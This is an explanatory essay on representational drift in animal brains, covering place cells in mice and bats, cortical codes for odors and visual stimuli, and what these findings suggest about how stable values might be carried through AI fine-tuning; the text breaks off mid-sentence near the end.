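# Representational drift in brains and the stability of AI values

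## What representational drift is and why it is a puzzle

Representational drift is a gradual change, over days and weeks, in the brain activity that accompanies the same sight, place or action. A neuron that fired when a mouse was in one corner of a familiar enclosure during the first week may be silent there in the third, and a previously silent neuron may fire there instead, yet the mouse finds its way as well as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven et al., 2025), a review of the field, covers reports of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. The amount of drift varies greatly between brain regions, and in some settings experimenters find hardly any.

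Drift is puzzling because a skill that lasts for months should depend on something in the brain that also lasts for months. The obvious candidate was a fixed set of neurons with fixed responses. If those responses keep changing, then either something else in the brain is stable, or nothing is and some process continually compensates for the changes.

### Tuning, readout and decoders

Neuroscientists describe a single neuron by its tuning, meaning how strongly it responds to each stimulus, place or action. The standard example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus, which animals use to form memories and find their way. A place cell fires when the animal enters one part of its surroundings and rarely fires elsewhere. A plot of its firing rate against the animal's position is called a tuning curve, and it has a hump where the cell fires most. Drift can move the hump, flatten it, or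 create one where there was none.

One cell carries little information about where the animal is, so researchers also look at population activity, the firing of many neurons at once. They write this as a list of numbers, one per neuron. If three neurons fire 5, 0 and 12 times a second, the list is (5, 0, 12). A list for several hundred neurons is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and drift is a movement of that point.

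The readout is the downstream part of the brain that turns population activity into behavior. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) describes the usual approximation of the readout as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, where each weight stands for the strength of a neuron's connection to the next area. If there are two neurons and both weights are 1, the activity (8, 2) and the activity (2, 8) both give 10. The behavior has no reason to change, because the sum is the same even though each neuron's activity has changed a lot. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) uses a similar two-neuron sum to show how a precise signal can coexist with neurons that vary widely. A direction in which activity can change without affecting the readout is called a null direction.

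A decoder often has the same mathematical form as a readout, but the readout is part of the animal's brain, while the decoder is a statistical tool that researchers fit to recorded activity to recover what the activity encodes. They use one day's recording and the mouse's known positions to find the weights that best predict position from activity, then test those weights on another day's recording. Researchers who study AI models use the same kind of tool and call it a probe.

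### Following the same neurons for weeks

To detect drift, researchers have to find the same neurons again days or weeks later. One way is calcium imaging. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it fires, so researchers make the neurons produce a protein that glows in response to calcium, film the glow through a small window in the skull, and match cells across days by position and shape. The other way is to implant electrodes, which pick up the voltage spikes of nearby cells. Researchers recognize each cell by the characteristic waveform of its spikes.

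Either method can mistake one cell for another, because two neurons may have similar waveforms, the brain moves relative to the electrode, and dim cells are hard to match. Surgery and long-term recording can also damage tissue. In *Representational drift*, Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) conclude that these problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect. Imaging and electrodes should harm tissue at different rates, yet both reveal drift at similar speeds. The speed also often stays constant for weeks, which would be unexpected after a single injury. I think most readers would be most persuaded by the observation that drift rates in the same animal can differ between contexts and depend on how familiar a stimulus is, since a slipping electrode would not produce that pattern.

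### A definition, and what it excludes

Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance on it. A task, for them, is a group of inputs about which a brain or an artificial network has to make decisions: images to classify, places in an enclosure, odors to tell apart. They put the idea into a simple layered network. An input $x$ enters, activity passes from layer to layer, and an output $y$ comes out. The activity at layer $l$ is

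$$h_l = h_{l-1} * w_l + \epsilon$$

where $w_l$ stands for the connection weights into that layer and $\epsilon$ for momentary noise. Now compare two dates. If $x$ and $y$ are the same on both, and changed weights have made $h_l$ different, the network has drifted.

If $y$ has changed too, and the animal or network performs better or worse than before, van der Veldt and colleagues call this learning or forgetting. The distinction matters for artificial networks, where training on a new task often severely worsens performance on an old one. The internal activity for the old task changes enormously, but this does not count as drift because performance changes too.

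The noise term covers changes in a neuron's response caused by attention, the cell's excitability, and chance events at its connections. These fluctuations return to a mean, so without drift, activity on day 30 would resemble activity on day 1 about as closely as activity on day 2 does. Drift accumulates, so the resemblance keeps falling. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulate a population in which every neuron has one preferred direction on a circle. The average gap between a neuron's preferred direction on day 1 and its current one climbs towards 90 degrees, the average gap between two directions picked at random. By then, a decoder from day 1 does no better than guessing.

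The equation is a little too narrow because it puts the cause of drift in the weights. In a model built by Haimerl and Machens, tuning shifts because the neurons become more or less excitable, while every weight stays fixed. Van der Veldt and colleagues accept that lasting changes in excitability can contribute to drift. It seems best to define drift by the change in activity, without specifying its cause. Researchers also differ on which changes count as drift. Micou and O'Leary exclude changes that make a code more precise or more economical over time, while other theorists treat a gradual move towards sparser activity as a form of drift.

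The requirement that inputs and behavior stay constant is harder to meet, because no living animal repeats itself exactly. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had fourteen adults look freely at pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks, with some pictures repeated. The places where people rested their eyes were less alike when more time had passed between two sessions. The input to the brain therefore changed even when the picture was the same, so some of what looks like drift in such experiments may be a change in where people look.

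Experiments on mice give reason to doubt that changes in behavior explain all of the drift. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) recorded each mouse's position, velocity and acceleration in a maze, along with the forces it applied to its headstage. If changes in behavior caused the drift, it should have been largest at the points in the maze where behavior had changed most, but it was about equally large everywhere. Driscoll and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on parietal cortex, the passage of time predicted a neuron's activity over weeks better than the measured behavior did. Neither result rules out an effect of behavior that nobody measured, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge.

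### Why stable behavior seemed to need stable neurons

Researchers once reasonably expected that if a neuron's firing closely follows some feature of the world, the firing will stay the same as long as the feature does. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* traces this expectation to the tight link between neurons and the world. The expectation also fit the standard account of memory, in which learning strengthens or weakens particular synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal one another, and the altered synapses hold the memory for as long as it lasts.

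Experiments on engrams, the physical traces of memories, strongly supported this account. Researchers made the cells that were active during learning sensitive to light. When they shone light on those cells days or weeks later, the animal behaved as if it remembered. *What makes memories last*, an essay in The Transmitter that discusses both the engram and drift views, points out that light activates whole cells, so the experiments do not isolate the role of the synapses. The light-sensitive cells might also only trigger recall in other cells that store the information.

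Evidence from synapses had already cast doubt on the idea of a fixed trace. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the branches of the receiving neuron, and a microscope can show whether a given spine is still there. Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, repeatedly imaged the same 14 branches in three mice over four days. Only 60.8% of the original spines survived to the fourth day. New spines appeared about as fast as old ones vanished, so the number per micrometer hardly changed. The spines that vanished were mainly small ones.

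That figure may not hold for awake mice, because Pfeiffer and colleagues imaged anesthetized ones. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, Rais and Wiegert (2026) point out that repeated anesthesia affects spine stability, and that published estimates of spine survival range from high stability to almost complete turnover within weeks. They used awake mice. Every four days for 16 days, they activated the same group of input neurons with light and recorded which spines responded. Most of the spines that responded did so in only one session; 12.0% responded in two and 1.1% in four. Yet the share of spines that responded on each branch stayed about the same across sessions. The total input to a branch was steadier than any of the synapses that supplied it, so synapses that respond inconsistently can together provide steady input.

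### How far neuroscientists accept drift

When several teams first described drift, many colleagues attributed it to slipped electrodes or bad analysis. Researchers can now follow single cells over many months more reliably, which has let other teams confirm some of the early findings, and opinion has changed considerably. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting at the Janelia Research Campus where about 100 neuroscientists voted on explanations for drift. Five of them voted before the talks that it was largely a measurement artifact or the result of weak statistics, but by the end nobody definitively held that view.

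This was not a random sample. The meeting announcement, Janelia Research Campus' *Causes and Implications of Representational Drift*, lists among the guests the three researchers who wrote the 2022 review and many others who work on drift. But the essay on engrams and drift reports the same agreement among eight memory researchers with a wider range of interests. All eight accept that drift is real, though they disagree about what it is for.

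Researchers also disagree about the concept itself. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health, who attended the Janelia meeting, told The Transmitter that the label leads people who study different processes to talk past one another. On this view, a brain's job is to adapt, and it never made sense to assume by default that its responses would stay the same. Driscoll and colleagues also have reservations about the name, because "representation" suggests an internal map of the world, and much brain activity may not be a map at all.

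Many neuroscientists still believe that connections between neurons store memories, despite drift. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that patterns of connectivity and synaptic strengths mainly maintain long-term memories. The respondents reached no consensus on which features or which scale matter. The majority view is compatible with drift if the pattern that maintains a memory can survive changes in individual synapses.

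### When a decoder fails

Much of the evidence for drift comes from decoders that are fitted on one day and do worse and worse on later days. This decline shows that the experimenter's decoder has gone out of date. It does not show that the brain has lost the information or that its own readout is failing too.

Haimerl and Machens simulated a network of 2,592 neurons that encodes images, letting the neurons' excitability drift from day to day while the connection weights stayed fixed. The network's true readout, which they knew because they had built it, still reconstructed the images as accurately as before. They then sampled 5% of the neurons, as an experimenter might, and fitted a decoder to the first day's activity to tell apart stripes moving in different directions. Its performance dropped substantially on later days because it had learned the neurons' first-day tuning, which shifted,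 instead of the fixed weights. A decoder trained on data from many days recovered much of the lost accuracy. The simulation shows that a decoder can fail while the readout stays accurate, but not that real brains work this way.

Decoders can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ordinary drift. Takashi Kozai works on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands, and writes that every one he has used needs constant resetting. *Decoder Drift* (Kozai, 2026) describes a sixteen-week study from his laboratory in which the circuit near an electrode in visual cortex broke down in a regular order, starting with the loss of inhibitory neurons in the input layer within two weeks. An engineer who retrained the decoder each morning would see only that the previous day's settings no longer worked.

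If drift scrambled every signal that the animal's own readout uses, and the readout never adjusted, the animal's performance would fall to chance, as the decoder's accuracy does. Its performance stays steady, so something in the brain either keeps drift out of signals the readout uses or compensates for it.

### What might hold a value in place

Whatever inside a system holds a memory, skill or value in place is its carrier. The word covers four quite different possibilities:

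- A component, such as a particular neuron, synapse or weight that keeps its role. An engram cell would be one if it went on doing the same job for the life of the memory.
- A direction of activity. Individual neurons may change as they like, provided that the weighted sum taken by the readout comes out the same.
- A pattern of relations. When Rule and colleagues applied an algorithm that knew nothing about the task to recordings from mice in a T-shaped maze, it found a T-shaped cloud of activity patterns. Such a shape can persist while the neurons that produce it change.
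- A process that corrects errors. Reward, rehearsal or a mismatch between two brain regions could pull the system back whenever its output starts to go wrong. Rule and colleagues argue that some correction of this kind is necessary in the long run, because accumulated changes would eventually exceed what redundancy can absorb.

The same question is more practical for artificial networks. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, changes the model's weights and may change its internal activity, but developers want some things to survive it. Three existing methods for preserving old skills roughly match three of the four senses. Engineers can freeze the part of a network that learned a task, restrict new learning to directions that do not interfere with that task, or keep replaying old examples to correct errors. Van der Veldt and colleagues judge that freezing prevents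 drift, while the other two methods allow it.

Those methods preserve performance on tasks that someone can test. A value, meaning a lasting disposition to favor some actions or outcomes over others, has to guide behavior in situations that nobody has listed in advance, so it is much harder to establish that the behavior has stayed the same. If an AI model's internal activity changes with each round of training but its conduct does not, one or more of the four carriers may be keeping that conduct stable. Which of them, if any, does a stable value require?

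## How place codes change in the hippocampus

Much of the argument about drift began with place cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus that experimenters can film with a microscope. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. For decades, neuroscientists expected a cell to keep the same field for as long as the animal kept visiting the same place. Electrode recordings supported this view, but most followed no more than a few dozen cells, usually for a week or less. In *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, Lee and Brandon (2023) credit the discovery of hippocampal drift to an experiment that a Stanford University team published in 2013.

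### Four mice on a track

The Stanford team used calcium imaging, through a microscope weighing less than two grams on each mouse's head. Four mice ran back and forth along an 84-centimeter track for water at either end. The team imaged them in ten sessions over 45 days and identified 2,960 cells, between 515 and 1,040 in each mouse.

The share of these cells active in each session stayed constant at about 31%, but the set of active cells changed between sessions. Of all the cells, 57% were active in only one or two of the ten sessions, and 2.8% were active in all ten.

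The team counted an active cell as having a place field only if its activity carried significantly more information about the mouse's position than the same activity with its timing shuffled. About a fifth of the cells active in a session met this criterion. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25% chance of also having one five days later, and about a 15% chance after thirty days.

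Part of this low overlap is probably measurement error. On average, the team detected activity in a place field on only 17% of the mouse's passes, and the fluorescent protein they used shows bursts of spikes much better than single spikes. A cell with a place field could therefore fail the test on a given day. But these errors should lower the overlap by about the same amount whether two sessions are five or thirty days apart, so the fall from 25% to 15% is better evidence of drift than either figure alone.

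Cells that regained a field usually had it in nearly the same place as before. The median shift was 3.5 centimeters, while the median field was 24 centimeters wide. So the main change in this experiment was which cells had a field.

The team then tested whether the cells that two sessions had in common were enough to locate the mouse. They fitted decoders to one day's data and tested them on data from the same day or a different one. The median error was nearly always below 7 centimeters within a day and about 7 to 13 centimeters across gaps of up to 30 days. The tests across days used only cells that had place fields on both days, which the researchers could identify because they had both recordings. The population retained information about position, but the test does not show how the rest of the mouse's brain, which has no list of these cells, would extract it.

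Other recordings in mice show changes in the location of fields as well as in firing rates. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) describe reports that maps of one environment come to differ over time as much as maps of two environments do, but they conclude in their title that the coding of context survives. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) imaged CA1 for up to 56 days and tracked thousands of fields as they formed, disappeared or persisted. Their mice were still getting better at the mazes, so some of the change may be learning, which van der Veldt and colleagues distinguish from drift.

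### Keeping the surroundings the same

Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* reports that some scientists suspected the track in earlier experiments might have smelled or sounded different from day to day, even if it looked the same, or that the mice might have run faster on some days than on others. If so, neurons that responded reliably to smells, sounds and speed would look unstable to an experimenter who had recorded only position.

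Jason Climer, Daniel Dombeck and colleagues tried to remove these differences in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (Nature, 2025). Their mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by screens that showed the same virtual maze in every session. A cone over each mouse's nose supplied the same scent every time, and white noise evened out the background sound. The researchers could also compare only runs at the same speed.

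Dombeck told Live Science he had been sure these controls would reduce the drift, but they did not. Only about 5% to 10% of the recorded cells fired consistently in every session, as conventional place cells would.

This share is not directly comparable with the 25% overlap that the Stanford team found after five days. It is the fraction of all recorded cells that stayed consistent throughout the experiment, while the Stanford figure is the overlap between the place cells of two sessions. Climer's team also recorded only a small part, perhaps 1%, of the neurons in the hippocampus.

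The stable cells were also the most excitable, meaning the most likely to fire in response to a stimulus. Climer's team could use a cell's excitability to predict how likely it was to drift. The Stanford team, however, had found that the number of sessions in which a cell was active or had a field was unrelated to how often its calcium signal rose or by how much. Their protein's weak response to single spikes may have hidden a relation, and they warned that better sensors could change their findings. *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience* reports that the precision of a cell's field on one day is also associated with how it drifts over the following days. It seems that cells differ in how prone they are to drift and that experimenters can partly predict which ones will.

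The treadmill makes the surroundings easy to control, but it may also affect how fast the code changes. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, mice explored a real track that floated beneath them while their heads were held in place. Their place fields changed over days about as fast as fields in virtual reality, and significantly faster than fields in mice that explore freely. Climer's experiment is good evidence that drift does not depend on changes in scent, sound or running speed, but weaker evidence of how fast a code drifts in an animal that walks around.

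### Elapsed time and repeated visits

If a mouse visits a track every few days, more time has passed by the tenth visit and the mouse has also run the track more often. Either time or experience could cause the drift. Two experiments published together in the journal Neuron in 2023 separated their effects.

Dorgham Khatib and colleagues looked at changes within a single day. They compared how much each mouse had actively explored a familiar environment with how much its CA1 map of that environment had changed. Lee and Brandon explain that the amount of exploration strongly predicted the drift, regardless of how much time had passed. Dori Derdikman, one of Khatib's supervisors, says in Technion's *New Discoveries about Spatial Memory* that the team had hypothesized that experience matters more than time.

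Over weeks, time affects place codes separately from experience. *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift* (Geva, Deitch and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from mice that visited two familiar environments at different intervals. An earlier conference abstract, *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift* (Geva, 2022), gives the intervals as two days and four days. On that schedule, a mouse visits one environment about eight times in 16 days and the other about four times. After 16 days, a change driven by time should be about equally large in both environments, while a change driven by visits should be larger in the one the mouse visits more often.

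Geva and colleagues found that the cells' activity rates changed with the passage of time, and that this change was common to both environments. Their spatial tuning changed with experience, separately in each environment. The changes in tuning were largely independent of the changes in rate, so a single drift score that covers both how strongly cells fire and where they fire would combine two processes that probably have different causes.

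The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an older experiment by Mankin and colleagues that fits the effect of time on firing rates. They recorded eight ten-minute sessions in the same box over two and a quarter days. The firing rates of CA1 cells grew steadily more different from those in the first session, while the fields of the example cells stayed in place. Rates changed less in CA3, a neighboring region that sends signals to CA1.

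The effect of experience on tuning is harder to reconcile with the Stanford result, in which returning cells kept almost the same field locations for a month. The two may still be compatible, because a cell's spatial tuning can change if its field widens or a second field appears, even when the center of the original field does not move.

Behavior also changes with experience. Both teams checked several aspects of the animals' behavior and found that variation in these did not explain the results. Lee and Brandon accept these checks but point out that an animal cannot be active without varying its behavior, so the findings are still consistent with variable behavior being a cause of drift.

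It is also unclear whether a code changes steadily throughout a visit or mainly when one visit ends and another begins. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. Using the same manipulation, they found evidence that drift occurs mainly around the transitions between visits, rather than building up continuously during each one. If that is right, ten short visits might change a code more than one long visit of the same total duration. Khatib's result, which ties drift to the amount of exploration, does not obviously predict this. An experiment that varied the number and length of visits separately could test it.

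Visits to other places might also affect drift. The hippocampus uses the same cells in many environments, so learning about a new one could disturb the code for an old one. Some researchers think this kind of ongoing learning is the main cause of drift. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, tested the idea by having mice repeatedly visit a familiar track over weeks and putting them in a novel environment for an hour after each visit. The code for the familiar track changed more slowly, whereas it should have changed faster if learning elsewhere causes drift.

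Elyasaf and colleagues propose that each memory occupies its own area in the space of possible population activity, and that the surrounding areas limit how far it can drift. On this model, the more memories an animal has, the less room each has to drift. Before the experiment appeared, Lee and Brandon had suggested that an animal may need steadier codes when it must tell more environments apart. Either explanation would fit the result. Deep artificial networks may behave differently, since van der Veldt and colleagues cite work suggesting that learning additional tasks speeds up their drift.

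### The stable code in flying bats

CA1 hardly seems to drift in bats. For *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) fitted seven Egyptian fruit bats with wireless microscopes and let them fly for puréed fruit in a room a little over five meters across. The bats made about 76 flights per session. Each bat developed its own routes and repeated them very precisely, and these routes accounted for 73.4% of all flights. The team tracked 562 cells over 63 daily sessions, or about nine sessions per bat.

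They divided each flight into short time bins and calculated how much information a cell's firing carried about the bat's progress along the route:

$$SI = \sum_i p_i \frac{r_i}{\bar r}\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the bat is in bin $i$, $r_i$ is the cell's firing rate in that bin, and $\bar r$ is its average rate. A cell that fires at the same rate throughout the flight scores 0. If there are four equally likely bins and a cell fires in only one of them, its rate there is four times its average, and it scores $\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times \log_2 4 = 2$. The team compared each cell's score with scores from shuffled versions of its activity, and 87.9% of the cells had significant tuning to flight.

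For each of these cells, the researchers correlated the average activity along a route on one day with the average along the same route on other days. The mean correlation fell by only 0.02 per day. The flights also became slightly less alike over time, and activity varied more on the routes that the bats flew less consistently. To see whether behavior could explain the decline, the researchers simulated how neurons with fixed fields would fire along the bats' recorded flight paths. The simulated tuning seemed to decline in much the same way as the real tuning.

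A second experiment tested a much larger change in behavior. On ten consecutive days, two of the bats flew for 20 minutes with the lights on, 20 with them off and 20 with them on again. The bats favored different routes in the dark, and ordinary maps of where each cell fired seemed to change. When Liberti and colleagues compared only routes flown in both conditions, they found no statistical difference between the stability of tuning across conditions and its stability within one.

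Only 2.6% of the 1,038 clearly visible cells that the team labeled by hand appeared or vanished between adjacent sessions. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, most cells were active in one or two sessions out of ten. Part of the difference may be mechanical. The bats' microscopes stayed firmly attached throughout the experiment, while the Stanford team removed each mouse's microscope after a session and put it back before the next. A slight change in focus can make a cell fade from the image, and Liberti and colleagues attribute most of their lost cells to such changes. But the Stanford team looked for signs of imaging problems and saw no discernible change in the cells' shapes and no substantial change in their brightness.

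The bat team also limited its analysis to adjacent sessions in which the image was highly stable, and to cells that it could identify unambiguously in at least two sessions. This selection of cells could in principle exclude cells that really were active just once, but the researchers say it removed almost exclusively cells that were very faint or at the edge of the image.

Liberti and colleagues suggest several reasons why place codes might be more stable in bats than in mice. Mice may have a less stable hippocampal code than other species. Electrode recordings have shown drift in mice within a single foraging session, while recordings in rats have been steadier. Attention and engagement in a task also affect stability. Bats also repeat their flights so exactly that researchers can compare the same movement at the same place many times. A mouse may pass the same spot at different speeds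 or in different directions, and if that mixture changes from day to day, an average over the passes will look unstable. The team predicts that other species will also have stable codes when their movements are as structured as a bat's flight.

The result of Climer's experiment is evidence against that prediction. The code still drifted even though the virtual maze was always the same and the researchers could match the animals' running speed. But the test is only partial, because mice that run at the same speed may still differ in posture, sniffing or attention.

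Stereotyped behavior might reduce drift as well as make stability easier to detect. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe evidence from zebra finches, which sing one well-learned song with very little variation. Activity in a brain area that controls the song drifts little during stereotyped performances, but it can drift more during practice or after sleep, when learning is most active. The bats were also experienced, because the researchers began collecting data only after at least five to ten foraging sessions, when the bats were already repeating their routes reliably. They then flew dozens of times per session with little change in tuning, so repetition alone is evidently not enough to make a place code drift.

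## How much codes change in different parts of the cortex

Recordings show that codes drift in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as well as in the hippocampus, which might be unusually prone to drift because it stores new memories quickly. The amount of drift in the cortex ranges from hardly any to almost complete turnover within a month, and it can differ between two stimuli that activate the same neuron.

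### Parietal cortex during a learned task

The posterior parietal cortex lies between areas that process sensations and areas that control movement. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) imaged neurons there for about a month in five mice that had already learned a virtual-reality task. A mouse started each run at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, between white or black walls. It then ran through a stretch that looked the same on every run, and had to turn left if the first walls had been white and right if black. According to Rule and colleagues, the mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time for weeks.

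In a separate group of mice, the researchers suppressed neurons in the parietal cortex on some runs by using light to activate inhibitory neurons there. Correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance. Suppressing one region can disturb others too, but the result suggests that the mice needed this region for the task.

On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished left-turn runs from right-turn runs better than chance, but they were not the same neurons each day. Only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Many neurons also had a peak in firing at a particular point along the maze. Over several weeks, the chance that a neuron's peak was still near the same point fell towards the level the researchers got by shuffling the neurons' identities. Other neurons gained a peak at a steady rate, so the share of neurons with one stayed constant.

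The team fitted a statistical model to each neuron to check whether changes in behavior could explain this. The model predicted the neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of run and the rewards. If only behavior had changed, a model fitted on one day should still have predicted the neuron's activity on another day from that day's behavior. The models worked on neighboring days, but over long intervals they were on average no better than a baseline. After about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or switched its relationship to behavior than to have kept it. Only about 7% of neurons had models that almost always still worked after 10 to 20 days.

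Only 4.7% of neurons reversed their preference, switching from firing significantly more on one type of run to firing significantly more on the other. If the neurons had exchanged identities at random, 45% to 50% would have done so. Neurons gained or lost a preference much more often. The rarity of reversals helps an old decoder keep working. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a sum on left-turn runs and subtract 1 on right-turn runs. The sum on a left-turn run falls from 10 to 7 if three of them lose their preference, and to 4 if three reverse it.

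Driscoll and colleagues found that decoders fitted on one day became less accurate over time but still did better than chance more than a week later. They conclude that a fixed readout could do that well, but a more accurate one would probably have to change along with the code. The mice were nearly always right, so a readout that only beats chance is not enough to explain their behavior. But these decoders used at most 100 neurons and became more accurate when the researchers added neurons, so a readout with access to the whole region might lose accuracy more slowly.

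Two of the mice later learned new wall patterns while they continued to run the old task. During this period, the code changed faster within a session but did not drift noticeably faster from day to day. In the hippocampus, by contrast, the code for a familiar track drifted more slowly when animals spent an hour in a novel environment after each visit to the track. Neurons that had recently responded to the familiar cues were more likely than others to respond to the new ones. New learning therefore seems to use the same changing pool of neurons that supports the old task.

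### Smells in the piriform cortex

Signals from the nose first reach the olfactory bulb, which passes them to the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that single neurons in the bulb keep relatively stable responses to odors over months. Many researchers had assumed that the piriform cortex identifies odors, which would seem to require a stable code there too.

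Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 piriform neurons in six mice for 32 days. They cemented the electrodes to the skull to keep them from moving. A typical neuron's spike waveforms on the first and last days had a correlation of 0.97, compared with an average of 0.31 for two different neurons on the same day. Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight neutral odors, seven times each.

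The researchers measured how well a neuron's response to an odor at one time predicted its response at another. Within a day, responses in half of the trials accounted for 94% of the variation in the other half. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses to the whole set of odors. The share of neurons that responded to an odor hardly changed, so the region had not stopped responding.

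After 32 days, a classifier, which is a decoder that picks one answer from a list, did little better than guessing. With data from only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, its accuracy fell over that period from 74% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%. Training it on several days of data did not help, although such training restored much of the accuracy in Haimerl and Machens's simulation, which had a fixed readout. The piriform recordings therefore show no sign of a similar fixed readout, but a stable signal could still be spread over more neurons than the few dozen that the classifier used in each mouse.

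To compare rates of drift, the team calculated the angle between the population activity for an odor on different days. The angle is 0 degrees if the patterns match and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. Because responses also vary from trial to trial, the researchers subtracted the variation within a day:

$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{\theta_{\text{between days}} - \theta_{\text{within a day}}}{\text{number of days}}$$

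If responses 16 days apart differ by 50 degrees and responses on the same day differ by 30, the drift rate is (50 − 30)/16, or 1.25 degrees per day. The average in the experiment was 1.3 degrees per day.

Daily exposure to an odor slowed this drift. One group of five mice smelled the same four odors every day for 32 days. In the second half of that period, the code for these odors drifted by 0.4 degrees per day, while the code for unfamiliar odors, which the mice smelled every eight days, drifted by 0.9 degrees. Another five mice had the same daily exposure for 16 days and then smelled the familiar odors only every eight days. In these mice, the codes for familiar and unfamiliar odors both drifted by about 1.0 degree per day, so exposure slowed drift only while it continued. A slipping electrode would not explain the first group's results, since the codes for the two sets of odors drifted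 at different rates in the same sessions.

Giving an odor an important meaning had no such effect. The researchers paired one odor with electric shocks in a single session, and the mice still tried to escape from it 16 days later. Yet its piriform code drifted by 1.2 degrees per day, about as fast as the code for neutral odors.

Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, built a computer model of the bulb and piriform cortex to explain these results. Between test days, the strength $J$ of each synapse changes according to

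$$\dot{J}(t) = \omega(\mu - J(t)) + \sigma J(t)\xi(t)$$

The first term pulls the synapse back towards an average strength $\mu$, at a speed set by $\omega$. The second adds random changes, with noise $\xi$ scaled by $\sigma$. Because $J$ also multiplies the noise, strong synapses fluctuate more than weak ones, as imaging of dendritic spines had suggested. While an odor is present, a much faster learning rule adjusts each synapse according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. The random changes cause drift, and learning during repeated presentations of the odor reduces it.

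The model's average drift rate is also 1.3 degrees per day, and 7.3% of its neurons respond stably to a given odor, compared with 6.6% in the experiment. But its responses are much too stable on another measure: after 32 days, the old responses still account for 35% of the variation in the new ones, while Schoonover and colleagues found 8%. The model shows that random synaptic changes combined with learning can produce drift at about the observed speed, but a model can match the average angle even when its individual responses persist too much.

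### Stripes and movies in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process most visual signals. Many of its neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, called the neuron's preferred orientation. Researchers measure it by showing an animal patterns of moving stripes, called gratings.

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed 12 mice the same gratings and the same 30-second natural movie once a week for five to seven weeks. About a fifth of the neurons responded to both, which let the researchers compare the two codes in the same cells. They calculated a drift index from two correlations:

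$$RDI = \frac{CC_{ws} - CC_{bs}}{CC_{ws} + CC_{bs}}$$

Here $CC_{ws}$ is the correlation between a neuron's responses within a session, and $CC_{bs}$ is the correlation between its responses in different sessions. A neuron with a correlation of 0.6 within sessions and 0.3 between them has an index of 0.3/0.9, or one third. The index is near 0 if responses stay as similar across weeks as they are within a day, and near 1 if they become unrelated.

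The drift index was higher for the movie than for the gratings in every later session, and in most mice the drift grew over the weeks. About 73% of the separate bursts of response to gratings kept a similar strength from the first two sessions to the last two, compared with 54% for the movie. Over four to six weeks, the preferred orientation of 96% of the tuned neurons moved by no more than one step in the series of gratings. The same neuron could therefore respond stably to the gratings while its response to the movie drifted. Poor tracking of cells would not easily explain this. The difference was small or absent in three of the mice, and the researchers could not identify why.

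The researchers ruled out several explanations based on how they presented the stimuli. Responses to the movie still drifted more than responses to the gratings when they cut the movie into short clips separated by gray screens, and when they removed the gaps between gratings. The same was true in three mice that saw the stimuli only on day 0 and day 42, so weekly repetition was not the cause. In two other mice, they scrambled the movie to remove its recognizable shapes but kept its simpler visual properties, and responses to the scrambled versions drifted about as much as responses to the original.

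Preferred orientation also drifts slightly. Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, measured it in six mice on 12 to 15 days over a month. It moved by a median of about 0.3 degrees per day, or roughly 6 degrees in 20 days. This agrees with the earlier result, because 6 degrees is smaller than the step between gratings. The rate can't be compared with the 1.3 degrees per day in the piriform cortex, because that figure describes the angle between two patterns of neural activity, not the angle of a line on a screen.

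Bauer's team then fitted mice with goggles that let them see contours at only one angle. After four weeks, the neurons' preferred orientations had moved about as far as they would have with normal vision, but they tended to move towards the angle the mice could see. Most of this bias disappeared after three weeks of normal vision. Bauer and colleagues call all these changes drift, although others would call the response to the goggles learning or adaptation.

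Their network model changes each connection weight $w$ by

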